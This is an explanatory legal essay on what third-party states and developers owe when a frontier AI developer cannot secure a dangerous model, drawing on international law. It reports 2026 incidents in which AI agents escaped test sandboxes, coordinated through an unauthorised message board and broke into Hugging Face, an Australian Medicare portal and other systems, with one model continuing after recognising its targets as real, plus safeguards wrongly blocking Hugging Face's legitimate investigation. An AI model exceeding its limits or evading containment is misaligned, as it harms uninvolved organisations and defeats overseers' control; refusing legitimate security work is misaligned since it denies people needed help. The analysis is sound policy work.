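# Residual duties of third parties when a frontier AI developer cannot secure a dangerous model

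## How a developer can fail to secure a model, and who the third parties are

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. When such a company loses control of a dangerous model, or cannot keep others from stealing it, the duty to prevent harm falls first on the company and its home state, the state whose law governs it. Residual duties are those that would bind third parties, such as another government or a competing developer, because the company and its home state have both failed.

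It is unsettled whether anyone has such a duty involving AI. International law has rules about what outsiders owe when others fail, but governments made them for mass atrocities, pollution, nuclear accidents and hostile operations over computer networks. Applying them to an AI model requires analogies, some much better than others.

Since 2026, models from two leading American developers have broken into the systems of organisations with no connection to those developers, including an agency of a foreign government. None of these incidents did great damage.

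### What it means to lose a model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that hold what the model has learned. They are stored as files, and anyone with the files and enough computing hardware can run the model. Most leading American developers keep their weights private and sell access to the model. Customers send requests to machines that the developer oversees and receive answers. This arrangement gives the developer control over the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could ban and report accounts that had used its model Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

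Other developers publish their models' weights. Users can then remove the model's safety constraints and run it on their own hardware, where the developer sees little of what they do. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless".

Cappos was talking about models that companies release on purpose. It is a fairly safe inference that the same holds for stolen models, since a thief has the same files as a lawful downloader. The stolen copy will still run if the developer deletes its original and closes every customer account. The thief can also make further copies, so recovering one does not prove that none remain. The remaining option is to find the machines running the copies and get whoever controls them to switch them off. Frontier models need a lot of specialised hardware, which narrows the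 search, but the hardware may be in a country where neither the developer nor its home state has any authority. This is the main reason to consider third parties.

A developer can fail to secure a model because the weights are stolen or leaked, or because the model acts outside its authorised limits while the weights stay where they are. In the second case, the developer can still stop the model if it notices what the model is doing. Both failures would occur together if a model copied its own weights to somebody else's servers.

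The remaining case is a developer that knows it cannot prevent either of these, even if neither has happened yet. Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), reported in September that AI companies can no longer guarantee that their agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer) will stay inside their testing environments. But no company can guarantee that it will never lose a secret, so if the lack of a guarantee were enough, every developer would have failed already. A developer that doubts its own containment can also stop. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models in the summer of 2026 for roughly this reason. So it seems better to count a developer as failing in this way only if it has good evidence that its measures will not hold and either carries on or already has weights it cannot guard.

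### The incidents of 2026

All the incidents that follow are of the second kind. In each, a model exceeded its limits, and neither company reported in its account that weights had left its possession.

The best documented case is the intrusion into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and datasets. In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and for many tasks it gave them neither internet access nor a way to communicate with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents obtained both anyway. An internal team saw signs of this in late May. The people who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand what those signs meant, and the company resumed its tests after some repairs. From 10 July, agents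 looking for solutions to a cybersecurity test used credentials they had found online to break into Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff connected the alarm to the intrusion the next day, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were responsible. For four days, the public knew about the attack but OpenAI did not know that its agents had carried it out.

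Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour with two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt (2026). These figures have some credibility because they come from outsiders, but the investigators worked within terms that OpenAI set. The company requested the investigation and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators spent six days on its premises. However, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from the redactions they mark, OpenAI withheld nothing important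 to their conclusions.

One of OpenAI's admissions matters more for legal purposes than the head count. Before July the company already ran automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning on many of its training runs, but not on the tests in question. OpenAI now believes that its current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Many duties of prevention require only the measures reasonably available, so that a party can meet the duty even if harm occurs. An admission that a working measure was close at hand and not switched on is therefore awkward for the party making it. (It is also hindsight. OpenAI had by then tuned the monitor on this very incident.)

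OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own records, starting on 23 July. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents mostly to a set-up mistake. Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing firm, had misunderstood each other, and machines that both believed to be offline were connected to the internet. Claude's instructions said that everything it could reach was part of a simulation, and it mostly acted as though this were true. In the worst case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published was downloaded and run on 15 real systems within about an hour,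 including one belonging to a security company that had no part in the exercise.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and stresses that no model tried to escape or copy itself out. The first claim is partly fair, but in the runs that did the most harm, the model identified the target as real in its written reasoning and kept going. Only the newest of the three models stopped. The distinction makes little difference to the victims. Anthropic told Irregular and began contacting the organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them when it published its account three days later, and neither had noticed anything.

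### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face and OpenAI are both American companies, so the victim and the developer in that case could turn to the same government. That was not true of the incident in Australia, where an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, early in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Like the models in the other incidents, it was running internally, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products.

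OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review that followed the Hugging Face affair. OpenAI told the Australians on 10 September, by emailing an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. This first warning came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of those days. The agency's staff first saw the message the following afternoon, and the Australian government then took about another week to get the news to the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) assembled this timeline from almost 100 pages of correspondence that the government released on 23 November.

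The agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has called the direct implications minor, which seems right, though he also called the incident completely unacceptable.

Two Australian bodies have since looked into the breach. One is a parliamentary committee on AI that already existed when the breach became public. At its hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company should have informed those affected much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports from the hearing that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five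 federal and state government websites, and that the company had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which agents acted in unintended ways. OpenAI's review, which reaches back to November 2025 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), was still going on, so the number of known victims is a minimum.

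Kwon also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. This case and Anthropic's two unsuspecting victims pose a problem for any theory of residual duties, because a duty that begins when another party fails is of little use if only that party knows about the failure. Treaties may already oblige some states to warn others of certain dangers, but in these cases the warnings came late and from companies.

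Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October. It recommended that the government place independent experts inside leading AI companies and make early access for security agencies a condition of training new models in Australia. The committee's final report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The committee suggests that developers training their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. These recommendations do not change existing law, as the law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

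The other body was a rapid review by government agencies. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a new regulator, but did not publish the full review. One recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

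The proposal responds to a gap in Australian law. OpenAI probably committed no crime under current law, according to ABC reporting relayed by Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026). No court has ruled on this, and the federal police opened no case because nobody had made a formal complaint. The government plans to bring legislation to parliament in 2027. The AI researcher Toby Walsh thinks it may not be enough, because he doubts that fines deter companies this rich. He would make their executives criminally liable.

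These incidents show that a developer's failure can harm third parties that never dealt with the developer, including a foreign state, and that the victims may not hear of it until months later. None of the incidents was a catastrophe, and no developer permanently lost control. OpenAI stopped the tests and locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Australia investigated a breach of its own systems. Nobody had to take over a job that OpenAI or the United States had given up on, so the incidents did not test residual duties.

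### Duties taken over, duties held all along, and permissions

People discussing that question can confuse four terms without noticing. The *primary duty* is the duty to prevent the harm, and it falls first on the developer and its home state. A *residual duty* binds someone else because the holder of the primary duty has failed. An *independent duty* is one that a third party already had, regardless of what anyone else did. A *permission* allows someone to act without breaking the law but doesn't require them to act.

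A family illustrates the difference between a residual duty, a third party's own duty and a permission. Parents must feed their child. If they stop, the local authority may have to take over, and its duty is residual because the task was the parents' and passed to the authority only when they neglected it. The child's school has its own duty to keep its staircases safe, however the parents behave. A neighbour is permitted to bring the child a hot meal, but she breaks no law if she doesn't, even if people think badly of her for it.

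Residual and independent duties are easy to confuse because both tend to become visible at the same moment, but the difference affects what a victim must prove. To hold an outsider to a residual duty, the victim must first show that the developer and the home state failed, which may be slow and politically difficult. With an independent duty, the victim only has to show what the outsider itself did or neglected. A residual duty lapses if the home state recovers control, while an independent duty continues for as long as its own conditions hold. A residual duty also need not release the party that failed first. Neglectful parents, for example, still have obligations after the authority starts feeding their child, and they may have to pay for the meals.

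An Australian "failure to prevent" offence would be a victim state's attempt to impose a primary duty on foreign developers through its own criminal law, so it would be neither residual nor independent in this sense.

### Six parties and one lost model

No single 2026 incident raises every issue, so it helps to invent one that does. Developer D, based in state A, loses control of a model, and A cannot or will not deal with it. Copies of the model are running on servers in state B, the *host state*, and damaging hospitals in state C. State E controls the chips and cloud services that D needs for its business. A rival developer, R, has built a tool that detects the copies.

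This scenario goes well beyond anything known to have happened. It assumes that the copies are out of D's reach, that the damage is physical, and that the home state has failed as well as the company. The last assumption has the least support in the events of 2026. Every party other than D and A is a *third party*, but their positions differ greatly.

The confusion just described is most likely with B. Suppose that B has to shut down the servers. If states must in any event not let others use their territory to harm their neighbours, B is fulfilling a duty of its own, even though it may seem to be doing A's job. B would have the same duty if the attackers were ordinary criminals with no AI model, so D's failure explains how the problem reached B but does not create the duty.

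C is the victim. Usually the interesting question about C is how far it is allowed to go to protect its hospitals when the machines attacking them are in another country. Australia did not have to face this question, since in no account of the Medicare breach did the agent run on servers in a third state.

E has done nothing wrong and hosts no copies of the model, but it has leverage over D. If E is bound to use that leverage, the most likely reason is that D and A have failed, so E is the clearest test of a residual duty between states. In practice, E's leverage is limited because the copies no longer depend on D. Cutting off D's chips might stop D from training another dangerous model, but it would not switch off any servers in B, and it might deprive D of the computing power it needs to help with the clean-up.

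R is not a state, so rules that bind only states do not apply to it directly, but it has a detector that nobody else has. The Hugging Face incident shows, on a smaller scale, how a victim can depend on other developers' tools in an emergency. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to investigate the intrusion, the safeguards on leading closed models, including Anthropic's, blocked some of the work because they misclassified it as an attempted attack, so the company turned to open-weight models instead. No rival had decided to refuse help, and Hugging Face was lucky that other tools were available. In the invented case there is no alternative to R's detector, and R has to decide whether to hand it over, to whom, and whether it may ask for money.

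## The home state's duty to prevent harm, and when it has failed

A third party can take over the home state's duty only if the home state had one. So before asking whether state E or developer R must step in, we need to establish what the home state, A, owed its neighbours when developer D lost the model, and what would count as a failure by A. No treaty settles this for frontier AI, so we have to rely on older rules about dangers that cross borders.

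### Why the developer's acts are not the state's

A state breaks international law when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its obligations. Lawyers call the question of whose conduct it was *attribution*. The standard rules are in *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law. According to an overview on Mondaq, a site for legal articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, bodies exercising governmental authority and, in certain circumstances, private parties acting on its behalf.

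A private AI company normally fits none of these descriptions, and the test for treating a private party as the state's agent is strict. In 1986 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. It still declined to treat the rebels' conduct in general as that of the United States, which did not have effective control of their operations. By that standard, D's failure does not count as A's conduct just because A subsidises D's data centres or buys its products. Similarly, the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal did not become an act of the United States just because OpenAI is an American company.

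The position is different if the government itself runs the model. Chesterman (2021) argues in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that a state is responsible for AI systems used by its agencies and subcontractors, even when a system goes beyond its intended protocols. States are already responsible for officials who exceed their instructions, and he sees no reason to treat software more leniently. If A's defence ministry had been running the copy that got loose, A could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the model had exceeded its protocols.

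Chesterman concludes that in the ordinary private case, D's conduct does not count as A's, but A is responsible for its own neglect if it had a duty to guard against harm across its borders and failed to do so. State C, whose hospitals are under attack, must therefore show that A owed it a duty of prevention and did too little, but need not show that A attacked anything.

### From smelter fumes to the climate

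In a July 2025 advisory opinion on what states owe each other over climate change, the International Court of Justice traced this duty back to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada had been damaging land in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the case is of serious consequence and the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. The smelter's position resembles D's, since a private company did the damage and the tribunal held Canada responsible.

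*Corfu Channel*, decided in 1949, arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and dozens of sailors died. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but the Court concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships. It stated a general rule that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

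The word "knowingly" makes this duty hard to apply to AI. A government that does not know about a breach has not knowingly allowed it, so a developer that keeps its incidents secret may be protecting its government from responsibility as well as itself. Later cases narrow this gap by requiring governments to be vigilant.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between the two countries. The Court held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid activities on its territory, or under its jurisdiction, that cause significant damage to another state's environment. This is a duty of due diligence, so a state can meet it even if the harm occurs. The standard can be forgiving. The Court found that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and consult Argentina, but not its duties to prevent pollution.

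The International Law Commission (2001) turned the case law into a second set of articles, on preventing harm across borders from hazardous activities. The articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm, including "ultra hazardous" ones, where disaster is unlikely but would be grave. The Commission considered listing the covered activities but decided against it, partly because new technology would soon make any list out of date. The lack of any mention of AI is therefore little evidence that the articles exclude it.

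A state that is likely to suffer from an activity has a right to take part in managing the risk, but it has no veto. In the invented case, C could have asked A long before anything went wrong how D was containing its models, though it could not have forbidden the training. The Commission also made territory the main test of who owes the duty. If D is incorporated in A but trains its models in a data centre in another state, that other state owes the duty of prevention for the training, and A's claim to jurisdiction over the same activity comes second.

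The articles are not a treaty, so they bind states only to the extent that they restate custom, meaning general practice that states accept as law. The UN General Assembly took note of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Pemmaraju (2023), the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject. The Commission's official record, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, last updated in 2015, lists no convention that grew out of them.

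The 2025 opinion made the duty more demanding, at least for the climate. According to the International Court of Justice, how much diligence a state owes depends on the obligation, the state of scientific knowledge, the risk of harm and the urgency. A state must do more as the possible harm becomes more probable and more serious. The Court called the standard "stringent" for cutting emissions under the Paris Agreement. According to a commentary from the University of Auckland, the Court applied the same stringent standard under customary law, which matters more here because custom does not depend on a climate treaty. Mondaq's *ICJ Issues Landmark Opinion on Climate Change* summarises the duty as one to regulate both public and private actors, with effective monitoring and enforcement.

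The Court also treated cooperation as a legal duty, in custom as well as in treaties, and repeated its point from *Pulp Mills* that states can manage shared environmental risks only by cooperating. However, its reasoning does not fully apply to a lost model. The Court stressed that climate change is unusual because it results from activities in all states together, so only a coordinated response can avert it. D's model got out of one company in one country. That looks much more like the smelter, and it makes A's responsibility easier to isolate. It also weakens any argument that everyone shares the duty because everyone contributed to the danger.

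Advisory opinions do not bind states, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out in *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences*. But all 15 judges agreed on this one, and it carries considerable weight.

### Whether damage done by software counts

The smelter sent out fumes, the pulp mills discharged waste into a river, and the mines lay in the water, whereas D's model sends network traffic.

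The 2001 prevention articles are hard to apply to harm done by software, because the International Law Commission limited them to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". It did this partly to exclude the damage that one country's economic policies can do to another. Software falls somewhere between economic policy and a clearly physical case such as sulphur pollution. If the copies of D's model switch off ventilators in C, the consequence is physical, and the articles need only a modestly broader reading to cover it. They are harder to apply to reading somebody's files. The Medicare breach, for example, had no physical effect on anyone, and the harm was not clearly "significant", which the articles also require. The articles best fit the catastrophic cases, which are the ones where people would want a residual duty.

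*Corfu Channel* offers a way round the problem because its rule protects other states' rights without specifying how they might be violated. Legal experts took this route in the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding study of how existing law applies to cyber operations. Under the Manual, as Mondaq summarises it, states should exercise due diligence to prevent anyone from using their territory or infrastructure for harmful cyber activities.

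Not all governments agree. Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific customary rule of due diligence for cyberspace. A could take that view and still accept everything the tribunal said about the smelter, so it would have a respectable argument that it owed C nothing until the damage became physical.

Mondaq also objects that a standard of diligence is hard to apply to machine-learning models because they are often "black boxes" whose decisions outsiders cannot follow. This objection seems weaker, because due diligence concerns what A demanded of D, such as containment, monitoring and prompt reports of incidents. An inspector can check whether a test machine has an internet connection without understanding the model's reasoning.

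Chesterman applies the ordinary rule to AI. In his view, even without a treaty, a state whose AI systems threaten its neighbours must exercise due diligence to prevent the harm and must notify them if it occurs. That is probably the safest statement of what A owes, though no international court has applied the rule to an AI model.

### From precaution and the right to life to a duty to regulate

Some lawyers think home states owe more than this. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) makes the most developed argument, contending that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. The paper describes two dangers, losing control of a system and a system having harmful goals, but does not focus on stolen or escaped models.

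1. Experts disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity, and nobody can give a reliable probability. But the probability is not zero, and the harm would be irreversible.
2. The precautionary principle deals with this kind of danger. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. They were thinking of the environment, but treaties have since applied the idea to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. It has become a general principle of international law.
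3. The principle obliges states to act and does not merely allow them to. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea made precaution part of due diligence, and held that the duty applies once there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
4. The right to life, which nearly all states recognise, points the same way. States must protect people from threats to life, including those that private companies create. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats, and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. In a case against Australia, the Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.
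5. States must therefore assess the risks of AI and pass laws to contain them. The European Court of Human Rights has said what such laws must cover for other dangerous activities: licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision.

Step 4 also explains why they turn to human rights. Companies have no direct obligations under international human rights law, so a complaint can only be brought against the state. Human rights bodies already hear complaints, whereas there might be no court with the power to decide a complaint based on the precautionary principle alone.

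Opponents of regulation object that this ignores AI's benefits. John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that the benefits are certain and the existential risk is speculative, so governments should wait until they know more. The reply is that the Rio Declaration refers to cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a given level of safety, and does not make protection depend on whether the benefits exceed the costs. Druzin and colleagues also point out that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of strong precaution, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This is a good policy answer to McGinnis, but it doesn't show that states have accepted a legal duty.

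#### Is precaution a general rule?

The argument is weakly supported here, and the article itself includes much of the contrary evidence. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised the precautionary principle as general or customary law. The organisation's Appellate Body had said in 1998 that the principle still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2007 Arie Trouwborst, a specialist on the principle, confined it to the environment. The tribunal that linked precaution to due diligence in 2011 spoke only of a "trend" towards making precaution customary law, and it was considering seabed mining.

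The principle's effect, where it applies, is also disputed. In one reading, which Druzin and colleagues attribute to the jurist James Crawford, precaution permits states to regulate under uncertainty but does not require them to. A could then restrict D's training and defend the restriction if a trading partner complained, but it would break no rule by leaving D alone. The International Court of Justice held in *Pulp Mills* that a precautionary approach does not shift the burden of proof. This rules out the strongest version of the principle, in which D would have to prove its model safe before A could let the work go ahead.

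The International Court of Justice's climate opinion gives a little support for applying the precautionary principle to AI. It includes precaution among the elements of due diligence, along with risk assessment, notification and a state's capabilities. In *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2025) cite these passages and conclude that the principle is "surely applicable" to artificial general intelligence, by which they mean AI far more intelligent than humans across the board. But the Court was discussing the climate, which is part of the environment, and Martin and Kelly assert more than argue that the principle extends to AI.

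A victim may not need the precautionary principle to hold A to account. The Human Rights Committee's test is whether a threat was reasonably foreseeable, and a victim can try to meet it without proving that precaution is a general rule. More importantly, the principle applies to uncertain dangers. Before D lost the model, A could say that experts disagreed about the risk. Once the copies are damaging hospitals, the only remaining uncertainty is how to stop them. The dispute over the principle therefore matters a great deal to whether A should have regulated D in advance, but hardly at all to what A owes afterwards.

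#### Whose lives must the state protect?

The argument is also weak where it extends the duty across borders. The Covenant obliges each state to secure the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", and the patients in C's hospitals meet neither condition. In response, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2017 advisory opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which held that states can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad when the damage originates in their territory. They think this clearly applies to any threat to life, including AI.

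The law is less clear than that, because the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite conclusion in April 2024. In *Duarte Agostinho*, six young people in Portugal had sued their own country and 32 others over climate change. The Court dismissed the claims against the other countries because the applicants were not under those countries' jurisdiction, and it refused to create a new form of jurisdiction for people harmed by foreign emissions. Someone in C who sued A in Strasbourg over an escaped model would immediately face this precedent.

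The jurisdiction problem hardly affects extinction, the danger that Druzin and colleagues care about most. Extinction would kill A's own population too, so A's duty to people at home is reason enough to prevent it, without applying the treaty beyond A's border. Jurisdiction becomes a problem for smaller disasters that harm C but not A. For those, the no-harm rule of *Trail Smelter* is the better tool, because A owes that duty to C as a state, and C's citizens need not have been under A's jurisdiction.

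#### The case against the United States

Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States is the obvious test case. Since 2023, some advocates of AI regulation have argued that it may already be violating the right to life. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 and allows other states, but not individuals, to complain about it to the Human Rights Committee. The Committee says that a state's duty to protect life covers companies based in its territory and foreseeable effects on people outside it. In 2023 an official American strategy for AI research listed "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence among its long-term concerns, so the government can hardly claim that it foresaw nothing. Licensing and supervision are well within its power. The advocates conclude that if it does not introduce them, it fails to take the adequate preventive measures that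 the Covenant requires.

The argument for foreseeability is weaker than it looks, because one sentence in a strategy document proves only that officials had heard of the risk, not that they should have expected it to materialise. The European Court often applies an even stricter test, which requires a "real and immediate" risk to life that the authorities knew or ought to have known about. Supporters reply that ChatGPT made the danger real to ordinary people and officials, but public alarm doesn't establish that a risk is immediate.

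The duty would not require the United States to prevent every death in the world that it could, because it covers only activities under US jurisdiction and requires only reasonable measures. But the United States rejects the Committee's reading of how the duty applies both to companies and to people abroad, and the Committee can only make recommendations. Another government would also have to be willing to bring the complaint.

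There is now much better evidence than in 2023 for a more modest claim, that a model will get out of a test environment and into a stranger's computers. A government can foresee this without foreseeing extinction. Since the intrusions of 2026, any government with a frontier developer on its territory knows that this happens and knows some of the measures that would help.

### Unwilling, careless or unable

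People who say that a state failed to prevent harm may mean that it broke its duty, or only that the harm happened. Under a duty of due diligence these are different claims, and the case of state A shows how much they can differ.

Suppose A has a competent regulator and full legal power over D, and D has information that would help to find the copies. A refuses to act because D is a national champion, and tells C to protect its own hospitals. This is a breach on almost any reading of the rules, assuming that they apply to software at all. C can demand that A start doing its duty and make good the damage, though it may take years to get anything from A.

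If A wants to help but can't because it never licensed D, never asked for incident reports and employs nobody who understands the technology, A caused its own inability. Diligence includes passing suitable rules, enforcing them and monitoring compliance, so A was in breach before the model got out. A lack of means would not excuse A indefinitely either. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea warned in its 2024 climate opinion that states may not use limited capabilities to unduly postpone their duties.

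Martin and Kelly worry about this sort of failure. They criticise the American AI Action Plan of July 2025 for seeking to repeal federal and state rules that hinder AI development, and they object to the revocation of an earlier executive order that had imposed safety standards and reporting requirements on developers. States may choose their own means of prevention, so deregulation is not in itself a breach. But a government that abolishes a reporting requirement without replacing it will find it harder to argue later that it could not have known of the danger.

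Finally, suppose A licensed D, inspected its security and required the best monitoring available, but a foreign intelligence service stole the weights anyway. A warned C within the hour and gave it everything that D knew about the model. The copies are running on servers in B, where A's police have no authority. As Chesterman explains, a state that has met the standard of due diligence is not responsible for accidents or for the malicious acts of rogue actors. It owes only notice to the states that may be affected, and he adds that for catastrophic risks this may be insufficient to avert the threat. A has breached no duty, but C's hospitals are no safer than if A had done nothing.

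The home state, A, could meet its duty and still be unable to prevent the harm. Even the richest government cannot recall a file that someone has copied, and it may not send its officers into another country to shut down a computer without that country's consent. A's inability would come mostly from these two limits, and no amount of diligence after the theft would remove either. But a court should not believe too readily that A did all it could, because countries with frontier developers tend to be rich and the duty becomes more demanding as the danger grows. If D had left a working monitor switched off, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face intrusion, A would have to explain why it had not required D to switch it on.

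A residual duty would matter most when A has done its best and the attack continues. If A refuses to act, a duty on outsiders would be a useful backup, but C can still press A to act. Once A has done its best, C has no duty left to enforce against A that would stop the attack. B may have duties of its own as the host of the servers, and somebody may have to pay for damage that D cannot cover. But if B is also helpless and no duty binds E or R, the attack on the hospitals can continue for as long as the thieves choose without any government having broken the law.

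Much therefore depends on what "failed" means in the definition of a residual duty. If it means that A breached its own duty, outsiders are free to stand by when A has met that duty but the harm continues, which leaves C with nobody to turn to. C would also have to prove A's negligence before it could ask anyone for help. If it is enough that A's efforts are not stopping the harm, C can quickly establish the failure with evidence from its hospitals, but then a state that did nothing wrong can impose burdens on others through bad luck alone. The no-harm rule and the human rights cases did not require a choice between these meanings, because they concern what the first state owes. Under the responsibility to protect, by contrast, the test for when the task passes to others is whether a state is "manifestly failing" to protect its population.

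## Residual responsibility under the responsibility to protect

The responsibility to protect is the doctrine that a state must protect its population from mass atrocity and that others must respond if it fails. The outsiders' duty was originally called a "residual responsibility", but the doctrine is a poor source for a rule about who must act when a developer and its home state have both lost control of a model. Governments narrowed the doctrine a great deal when they accepted it, and even the original version dealt with a different kind of failure.

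### From a right to intervene to a responsibility

The doctrine grew out of two controversies in the 1990s. In 1994 the UN Security Council refused to take steps that might have stopped the genocide in Rwanda, although some of its permanent members knew that people connected to the government were planning it. In 1999 the NATO countries intervened in Kosovo without the Council's authorisation, which many critics considered illegal. Kofi Annan, then the UN Secretary-General, asked governments to agree on what outsiders should do in such cases. In response, Canada set up a 12-member panel, the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, which published *The Responsibility to Protect* in 2001.

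The panel, usually known as ICISS, disliked framing the debate around a "right to intervene". It thought the phrase drew more attention to the claims of intervening states than to the people in danger, neglected prevention and rebuilding, and made objectors look anti-humanitarian. ICISS preferred to start from the people who need protection. Their own state has the first responsibility to protect them, partly because it is usually best placed to do so, and the broader community of states has a residual responsibility. This moved the debate from a permission to intervene to what at least sounds like a duty to protect.

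According to paragraph 2.31 of the report, the residual responsibility takes effect when a state is clearly unwilling or unable to protect its people, or is itself committing the atrocities. It also takes effect when actions in one state directly threaten people outside it.

The trigger for danger to people outside the state looks most like a rule for a lost AI model. It does not require an atrocity or, as worded, any failure by the state. If D's model were attacking hospitals in C from servers in A, other states would have a responsibility to respond even if A was doing its best to stop the attacks. If the copies were running in B, the threatening actions would be taking place in B, so the trigger would apply to B instead of A.

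But ICISS explained in its foreword that its guidance was for states facing calls to protect people in other countries, and that a state whose own people come under attack should look to the law of self-defence. The outside-danger trigger therefore offers little guidance on how C may defend its hospitals. It is more relevant to E, which has leverage over D but is not under attack.

ICISS set a higher threshold for military intervention, but it accepted a wide range of causes. The harm had to be large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, either under way or imminent. Loss of life counted with or without genocidal intent, and it could result from a state's deliberate action, its neglect or its inability to act. ICISS saw no basic moral difference between killing by states and killing by others. Paragraph 4.20 even includes overwhelming natural or environmental catastrophes, if many people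 are dying or likely to die and the state concerned cannot or will not cope or call for help. An escaped model that killed thousands of people while their government did not act would fit these criteria fairly easily.

ICISS called its proposal an emerging guiding principle and wrote that there was "not yet a sufficiently strong basis" to claim a new principle of customary international law.

### What governments accepted in 2005

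Governments took up the idea four years later in the *2005 World Summit Outcome* (2005), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* reproduces the two relevant paragraphs. In paragraph 138, each state accepts that it must protect "its populations" from genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and ethnic cleansing. In paragraph 139, states make two promises about what everyone else will do, one stronger than the other.

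The first promise is that the international community, acting through the UN, "has the responsibility" to use diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means to help protect populations from the four crimes, whether or not any state has failed to do so. In the second, governments say they are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, on a case-by-case basis, but only if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their populations. This can include action under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Council to impose sanctions and authorise force.

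The list of harms is much shorter than in the 2001 report. It no longer includes natural catastrophes or danger to people outside the state. Large-scale loss of life now counts only if it results from one of the four crimes.

Governments also reduced the number of bodies that could act. ICISS had preferred the Security Council but proposed alternatives in case it failed to act. If the Council rejected a proposal or did not deal with it in reasonable time, the General Assembly could consider it, or a regional organisation could act within its own area and seek approval afterwards. ICISS also wanted the five permanent members to agree not to veto interventions that otherwise had majority support when their own vital interests were not at stake. In 2005 governments kept the Council and dropped both the alternatives and the restraint on vetoes. They also agreed to act on a "case-by-case" basis,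 which removes any suggestion that the Council must treat similar emergencies alike.

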